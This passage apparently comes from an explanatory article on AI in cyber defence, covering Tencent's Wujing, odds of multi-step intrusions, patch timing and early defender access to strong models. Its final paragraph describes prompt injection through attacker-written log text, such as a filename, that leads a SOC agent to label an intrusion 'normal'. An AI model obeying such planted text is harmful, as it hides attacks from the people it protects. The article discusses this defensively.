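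For Wujing, too, only Tencent's description is available. The launch notice does not explain what a customer has to supply, how the product chooses its steps or what its findings look like, and it contains no measured results. A buyer would need to know how many planted flaws Wujing finds in a test system, how many of its findings are false and how it behaves on live systems, where placing 10,000 test orders in a real shop, for example, would disrupt the business. The shared servers may also hold details of many companies' weaknesses, which would make them an attractive target.

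### Whether defenders can keep up

Fu explained in the talk that an attacker needs only one way in, but an attack is usually a chain of steps, and a defender who blocks one step makes the attack much harder. AI lets attackers build these chains faster and try more of them.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an intrusion takes five steps and the defender has a 30 percent chance of blocking each one. A single attempt succeeds about 17 percent of the time, but an attacker who tries ten separate routes has an 84 percent chance of succeeding on at least one. If the defender raises the chance of blocking each step to 50 percent, the attacker's chance over ten routes falls to 27 percent. These figures slightly overstate the attacker's chances, because in practice several routes may run into the same barrier. They support Fu's advice, reported by 环球网, to find every asset and raise the general level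 of protection instead of trying to make every point impregnable.

Defenders have some advantages over intruders. They can read their own source code, look up which machines matter, and test openly, while an intruder has to guess and avoid detection. They also have records of past attacks, although each company sees only its own. 方 and colleagues recommended sharing this data for defence.

Some defenders also get the strongest models early. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Cisco worked with Anthropic on that model, also obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and used both to stress-test its defences. The selected organisations had a head start only until June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general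 use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Whether a stronger model helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether it improves more at finding flaws or at exploiting them. A model that improves mainly at exploiting flaws will help attackers more, because they need a working attack and can often learn where the flaw is from the published fix. Defenders have to find a flaw to fix it, but they can often fix it without building a working attack.

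Companies that are slow to install security patches are most at risk when AI speeds up attacks. If attackers need 21 days to turn a published patch into an attack and a company takes 30 days to install it, the company is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days.

Finding more flaws helps a defender only if somebody can also repair them safely, and a hurried patch can break the system it was meant to protect. This somewhat strengthens Ding's 2020 argument for the cloud, since a large provider has the resources to test its patches properly. AI probably helps a company that has too many alerts and repairs its systems quickly, but it may leave one that repairs them slowly worse off.

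Attackers can also target the defending agent. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) surveys how attacks on AI and attacks that use AI interact, and a SOC run by agents is exposed to both. Its agents read logs that contain text written by attackers, such as the name of an uploaded file, and that text can carry a prompt injection that leads the agent to return "normal". The error rate in the alert example, one real intrusion in 19, applies only if nobody is trying to fool the agent. An attacker who has practised on the same product might get past it every time. A company can limit the damage by sending certain alerts, such as the creation of a new administrator account, to a person regardless of the agent's verdict.
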